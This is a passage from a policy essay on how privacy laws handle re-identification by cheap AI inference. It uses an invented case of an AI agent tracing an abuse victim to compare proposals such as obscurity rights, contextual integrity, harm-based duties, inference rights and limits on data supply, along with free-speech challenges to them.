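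State privacy laws depend less on lists. California and Virginia exempt "deidentified" data, which nobody can reasonably link to a particular person. To use the exemption, a company must take precautions against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and require recipients by contract to follow the same rules. The Federal Trade Commission recommended a similar combination in 2012.

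| Rule | What decides whether data is covered | If identification gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | A list of 18 identifiers and the hospital's actual knowledge | Almost nothing changes |
| HIPAA expert determination | An expert's view of the risk | New reviews may fail, but old approvals needn't expire |
| GDPR | Means that someone is reasonably likely to use | More data is covered, including old data |
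| California and Virginia | Whether anyone could reasonably link the data to a person, plus the company's promises | More data is covered, and the promises still apply |

A small clinic can follow a fixed list without hiring a statistician, and it can know today whether a release will be lawful next year. But the list leaves patients at risk if their records contain clues that regulators didn't think of when they wrote it more than twenty years ago.

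California's definition of personal information also includes inferences that a business draws about a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour to create a profile. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see these inferences, even if the business made them from public records that the law doesn't otherwise cover. So if a large supermarket marks a customer's profile as "probably coeliac", the customer can ask to see the entry. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as the software it used to make the guess. Washington State's 2023 health privacy law similarly covers health information that a company uses algorithms or machine learning to derive from other data.

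These rules help only people who suspect that a profile exists and know which company to ask. They also don't stop the company from making the inference.

### Whether to keep the gate

The American law professor Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that definitions of this kind can't work for long. A list like HIPAA's always leaves out the next type of data that someone learns to exploit, as happened with Netflix's film ratings. Ohm compared updating such lists to playing whack-a-mole. A broad definition like Europe's has the opposite problem, because it covers nearly everything once re-identification becomes easy. Ohm wanted legislators to stop assuming that data without identifiers is safe, and to weigh the risks and benefits in each industry instead.

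Nadezhda Purtova developed the objection to the European definition in *The law of everything* (2018). She pointed out that the words "relating to" are very broad, as is the concept of identifiability. Data can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Her example was a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where a project combined information about crowds and noise with weather data to predict trouble. If the authorities used rainfall data to decide how to treat people in the street, it might be personal data. Purtova accepted that such uses can harm people, but she worried that if duties as demanding as the GDPR's applied to all information, nobody could comply with them or enforce them.

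Purtova's prediction hasn't quite come true. The Court confirmed in *SRB* that the definition of personal data has limits, and regulators now accept that data can be anonymous for some holders. But these limits depend on holders lacking the means to identify people, and cheap AI gives them those means. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, who studies how European courts and regulators define personal data, thinks they are still adjusting the balance between covering too much and covering too little.

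Defenders of limiting privacy law to personal data argue that some data users need to fall outside the law. Medical researchers may need records from thousands of patients whom they can't realistically ask for consent, and the patients gain little if every laboratory has to treat a coded scan like a named one. Companies also want to know whether the law applies to a project before they start it. Ohm's proposal to judge risk flexibly in each industry would give them less certainty than a definition does.

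They also argue that companies need an incentive to remove identifying details, because doing so costs money and makes data less useful. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, an essay on the EDPB's draft, warns that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will continue to process personal data under more complicated rules, which wouldn't help the people the data describes.

The incentive to anonymise data works only if companies can take their data outside the GDPR by doing so. If AI agents can identify people from almost any detailed record, only statistics about large groups will count as anonymous. A company that wants detailed records will then gain nothing by removing a few more identifying clues, because the GDPR will apply either way. The law could keep some of the incentive by rewarding partial measures. The GDPR already does this to a small extent, since pseudonymisation can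 help a company show that it has protected data properly.

Chiara quotes another proposal by Stalla-Bourdillon that could also help. Anyone who receives supposedly anonymous data would have a duty not to try to re-identify the people in it. California already requires businesses to impose a similar duty by contract. Unlike the GDPR's test, such a duty doesn't depend on whether identification is currently difficult. If Deloitte had had this duty in 2019, it would still apply to the shareholders' comments today, even if a new model could work out who wrote them.

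## Rules that do not depend on harmless fragments

Besides a duty not to re-identify people, scholars and legislators have proposed broader rules that would still work if combining data took no effort. They disagree about what these rules should restrict, as a single case shows.

Suppose a woman leaves a violent husband and moves to another city. He pays a firm to find her. The firm buys supermarket loyalty-card records, a log of tyre-sensor numbers from roadside receivers, and an archive of posts from a forum for amateur string players. None of these contains her name. The husband tells the firm's AI agent that she is a nurse who works nights, has coeliac disease and plays the viola. The agent finds a forum user who asked about orchestras in a new city the week she left, and a loyalty card used there ever since to buy gluten-free bread. It also finds a car that is at the hospital at night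 and on one residential street during the day, and the firm sends the husband the name of that street.

The case is invented, but data brokers have sold addresses to stalkers. The law professor Thomas Kadri gives two examples in *Brokered Abuse* (2024). Liam Youens paid a broker $109 for Amy Boyer's work address and shot her dead there. In 2013, another stalker bought a judge's home address for less than $2 and fired at the judge's house, missing his head by 1.6 inches. Those brokers sold an address directly, but in the invented case nobody has one to sell until the agent works it out.

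### A right to be hard to find

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger want the law to protect obscurity directly, rather than rely on searches being difficult. In 2026 they distinguished small losses of privacy ("nicks") from large ones ("chops"). American law forbids some chops, such as secretly recording a phone call, but usually treats a nick as too small to count. But nicks add up, and people get used to them. The same disclosure can also be a nick for one person and a chop for another. Most people hardly care that strangers can find their address online, but the woman in the example may have to move again.

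Hartzog and Selinger would ask whether a kind of exposure foreseeably damages people's ability to live with dignity, which includes moving about freely, forming close relationships and taking part in politics. Protection wouldn't shrink as surveillance spread, because it wouldn't depend on whether people had come to expect the exposure. They would combine outright bans, such as one on face recognition, with narrower duties for companies, including strict limits on recombining identifying data, rather than rely on a single constitutional right. The firm would probably exceed those limits when its agent linked the loyalty card to the forum user.

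Kadri and two colleagues have designed one of the narrower duties in detail. Now, someone hiding from an abuser may have to ask hundreds of brokers to remove her details, then keep checking that the details haven't reappeared. Under the plan, she would make one request, supported only by a sworn statement that she has suffered abuse. A government registry would store her name, date of birth and similar details in scrambled form, which brokers could compare with their files but could not read. Brokers would have to stop disclosing her information, along with records about relatives, housemates or employers that could lead to her.

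The firm would break this rule by selling the street name. But the registry wouldn't remove her from the three datasets, because a loyalty-card number can't be matched against a list of names.

Obscurity also protects people whom others have good reason to look up. Kadri himself notes that someone might avoid an abusive partner by finding a restraining order against that person through a data broker. Under the plan, a violent man could hide his record by swearing falsely that he was the victim. The plan's proponents reply that demanding police reports would exclude many real victims, that few people would risk a false sworn statement, and that the original records would stay in the courthouse. They also argue that a false registration wouldn't affect anyone else's legal interests. But it could endanger the man's next partner.

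### The norms of the setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. She describes each flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which the information is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness in confidence, but telling the patient's employer the same information breaks the norms of medicine.

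By this standard, the firm does wrong before its agent infers anything. Shoppers let a supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts, and don't expect those records to help strangers find them. Musicians on a forum write for other musicians. The standard applies even though a single purchase reveals little and anyone can read the forum.

Companies can change norms, though. Once most supermarkets sell their records, a judge might conclude that selling them is normal. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms are only a starting point, and that we should also ask whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting, such as health in medicine. She can therefore condemn practices that everyone has got used to. But judges would have to agree on what a supermarket or a forum is for, which is harder than agreeing on what a hospital is for.

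Nissenbaum herself raised another difficulty in 2019. Mouse clicks, motion-detector signals and bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning on their own, so it is unclear which norms govern them. Few drivers, for example, have an opinion about who should receive a tyre's identification number.

European law already includes a limited version of her idea. A company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one. But that rule applies only to personal data, so it still depends on whether a fragment identifies anyone.

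### Use and harm

Daniel Solove wants legal duties to depend on how much harm a use of data causes or risks, with less attention to where the data came from. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he criticises laws that give extra protection to categories such as health and religion. Because software can infer these things from ordinary data, he thinks such categories cover either almost everything or too little.

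A city could then use the same loyalty-card records and tyre log to plan bus routes, with few restrictions. Tracing a woman for the man she fled is one of the most dangerous uses of data, and the firm would be responsible whether it bought her address or inferred it.

But the firm may not know why its client is looking for her, and may prefer not to ask. Kadri points out that laws requiring proof of intent reward this ignorance. A California law forbids posting a registered stalking victim's address online, but only if the person posting it means to threaten the victim or incite someone to cause imminent harm, so a broker that sells to everyone without asking why is unlikely to break it.

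A duty of care avoids this weakness. After Amy Boyer's death, her mother sued the broker, and in 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a business selling a client information about another person must take reasonable care, because stalking is a foreseeable risk. The firm would then have to find out who its client was and why he wanted the information. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so a rule based on use also needs a regulator who inspects firms beforehand.

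### Reasonable inferences

In 2019, the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating the inferences drawn from data. They argued that European law gives people more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it. In a 2014 case, for example, the Court of Justice held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration file were personal data, but the official's legal analysis of them was not.

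Their "right to reasonable inferences" would apply to inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
3. that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

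The person concerned could challenge the result afterwards.

The firm would probably fail the first test even if its agent never made a mistake, because it would have to justify using shopping records to trace someone in hiding. The right would also help another viola-playing nurse whom the agent picked by mistake. Rules against revealing private facts may not protect that nurse.

Requiring inferences to be accurate could encourage companies to collect more data. A supermarket that guesses from bread purchases that a customer has coeliac disease could make the guess more reliable by buying pharmacy records. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first test is meant to prevent this, because improving a prediction doesn't make pharmacy records an acceptable basis for it. However, regulators would then have to decide which data is acceptable for which purpose, in thousands of combinations. They would probably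 publish lists to save time, and companies would find data that the lists didn't cover.

### Cutting off the supply

Legislators have made more progress in limiting who can get data. With encrypted tyre sensors, for instance, the firm would have had no useful log to buy.

California's Delete Act lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their information. The state opened its online platform for these requests on 1 January 2026, and more than 600 brokers receive them, according to Jackson's *California's Privacy Delete Button* (2026). Brokers had to start deleting data on 1 August. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) that more than 300,000 people were due to have their data deleted, which is less than 1% of the state's population.

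A second Californian law, signed on 27 September, covers businesses that aren't brokers. Currently, a shop that receives a deletion request can keep any data about the customer that it bought from someone else. From 1 January 2027 it will have to delete that data too, as CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains.

Neither law would reliably protect the woman, even in California. The Delete Act doesn't cover public records or a supermarket's data about its own customers. A broker that had bought the loyalty-card records wouldn't find her name in them, so it would have to work out which card was hers before it could delete her data.

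A ban on selling the data avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone can identify her. New Jersey's data broker law, which took effect in June 2026, bans some sales of sensitive data. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that brokers needn't register until spring and that the state will consider complaints that the law is unclear when it enforces the ban. Solove's criticism applies here too, since few legislators would think to list bread or tyre numbers as sensitive.

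The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require federal agents to get a warrant for data that they now buy, such as phone locations. According to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, the House of Representatives passed the Act in 2024, but the Senate rejected Senator Rand Paul's amendment to attach it to a renewal of Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The Act has returned as part of a House bill that would also extend Section 702 for four years.

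Supporters of the purchase ban have some leverage because the government wants Congress to renew Section 702, which lapsed on 12 June 2026. A court's earlier approval allows collection to continue, probably until March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress in November, opposing a renewal without proper debate and asking it to end warrantless purchases from brokers. By 18 November, Congress hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, so the purchase ban is still only a proposal. The Brennan Center (2026) cites an official working group's warning that nobody in the intelligence agencies knows exactly what they have bought.

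Limits on supply have drawbacks. Kadri acknowledges that brokers help people trace heirs, detect fraud and distribute money from class actions. The limits also don't cover public posts, so critics can say that a determined searcher will always find something. But incomplete limits can help, because a searcher becomes confident when independent sources agree. Without the tyre log, the agent would have known which supermarket the woman used, but not which street she lived on.

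### If secrecy fails anyway

Some people expect all such rules to fail. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin argued that cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, and that the choice was who could use them. He imagined two cities with cameras everywhere, one where only the police see the pictures and another where anyone can look through any camera, including those inside the police station. Brin preferred the second, where citizens could watch officials and catch each other spying.

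A 2026 essay prompted by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes a similar argument about AI. Its author expects fear of terrorism and war to lead to mass surveillance, which will then spread to less serious uses. The author doubts that society can keep politely ignoring what software reveals, and would rather use surveillance to catch officials who abuse it. The author also thinks people should become more tolerant of harmless deviance, and expects it to prove much more common than it looks. The author, who is gay, thinks gay people won acceptance partly because others discovered how many of them were ordinary. The essay also argues that if most drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 miles an hour, a government that tracks every car should change the limit.

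This position has an advantage over the five proposals because it doesn't rely on hiding anything, so better software can't defeat it. If the firm had to publish a log of its searches, the woman might also learn that someone was looking for her, though this would help only if she saw the entry before her husband reached the street.

In 2008, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued against Brin that equal visibility doesn't produce equal power. If a police officer and a citizen can read each other's files, the officer can still arrest the citizen, who has no comparable power. Brin answered that citizens have restrained powerful people mainly by being able to watch them. His answer is a good argument for exposing officials to scrutiny, but not for exposing everyone else.

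Tolerance also tends to come late. Gay people organised for decades before most of the public accepted them, and many could do so only because their employers and the police didn't know who they were. In 1958, the Supreme Court allowed the civil rights organisation NAACP to keep its Alabama membership list secret, because members whose names had been revealed earlier had lost jobs and received threats. A state that could infer membership from phones and letters wouldn't have needed the list. The essay concedes that exposure is still more dangerous in some other countries. Dissidents there need protection before their government comes to tolerate dissent.

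### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits any rule against spreading true information. The leading case on data sales is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), about the Vermont prescription law that Jane Yakowitz and Daniel Barth-Jones had criticised. Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out certain speakers and what they wanted to say. Justice Anthony Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances.

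The decision creates a difficulty for Solove's approach, because Vermont had distinguished between uses, roughly as he recommends. It creates less difficulty for a broad limit on sales that treats all buyers alike.

A right to reasonable inferences could be even harder to defend. Yakowitz, who now publishes as Jane Bambauer, argues that the First Amendment applies whenever the government deliberately interferes with someone's attempt to learn something new. Other scholars reply that a file sold to one customer is a product and contributes nothing to public debate. They can cite a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court gave a credit report, sent privately to five subscribers, less protection than speech on matters of public concern. A street name sold to one man looks much more like that report than a newspaper article.

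Courts are now deciding how far a state can go in hiding home addresses. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a lawyer found a judge's address, murdered her son and shot her husband. The law lets judges, police officers and prosecutors tell a business to stop disclosing their address. The business then has ten business days to comply, and can owe at least $1,000 per violation even if it wasn't careless, according to Wildstein (2026), in *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault*. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC, No. 25-1555 (3d Cir.)*, the free-speech group FIRE stresses that the law applies even to addresses that remain available in public records, and adds that nearly 20,000 officers have handed their claims to a single company, which can sue for them. EPIC (2025) urged the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to uphold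 the law. The court was still considering the matter in September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

On 27 October, the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges thought it restricted speech based on its content and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. It let officials sue a business without first telling it to remove their details, so a law that requires a warning may survive.

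The registry for abuse victims would give brokers such a warning and cover only people at particular risk. But it would also restrict public records, which makes it easier to challenge than California's Delete Act. Spokeo and other people-search companies are already suing over a Connecticut law that lets consumers delete online profiles containing their personal information. Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech* reports their complaint that the law singles out companies that publish publicly available material.

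A limit on government purchases is much easier to defend against this kind of challenge. The broker can still publish its data and sell it to anyone else, and the First Amendment doesn't require the government to buy it.

### Inferences made in private

Even a constitutional rule is of little use if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. In the invented case, the five approaches would depend on different events, some much easier to notice than others.

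| Approach | What the firm or its supplier does wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurity | Sells the address of someone on the registry | An inspector who compares the firm's sales with the registry |
| Context | Passes on shopping records for an unrelated purpose | An auditor who reads the supermarket's contracts |
| Use and harm | Takes the job without checking the client | The police, probably after an attack |
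| Inference | Links the card, the forum user and the car | Perhaps nobody outside the firm |
| Supply | Buys or sells data that the law keeps off the market | A regulator who inspects brokers' accounts |

Sales leave contracts and payments behind, but an inference may exist only in an agent's working notes, which the firm can delete. Regulators could require firms to keep those notes, though a dishonest firm would run the search on another computer. Regulators could also plant invented people in commercial datasets and see who tried to contact them. Owners of mailing lists have long used false addresses to catch customers who reuse a list without paying. This shows that someone has misused a dataset, but not what they concluded about the real people in it.

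Discrimination law offers another method. A court can't observe why an employer rejected someone, but it can compare how the employer treats different groups and demand an explanation for any difference. A regulator could similarly send an insurer applications that differ only in the attached shopping history, and check whether applicants whose purchases suggest an illness get worse offers. This works for organisations that make many similar decisions, but it wouldn't detect an employer who used an inferred pregnancy to deny one woman a promotion.

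The husband may not need the firm. He could run an open-weight model on his own computer and have it read the string players' forum, which would involve no broker, no sale and no company that a regulator could inspect. Even if he learned only which orchestra his wife had joined, he could use its concert announcements to find out where and when she was likely to perform.
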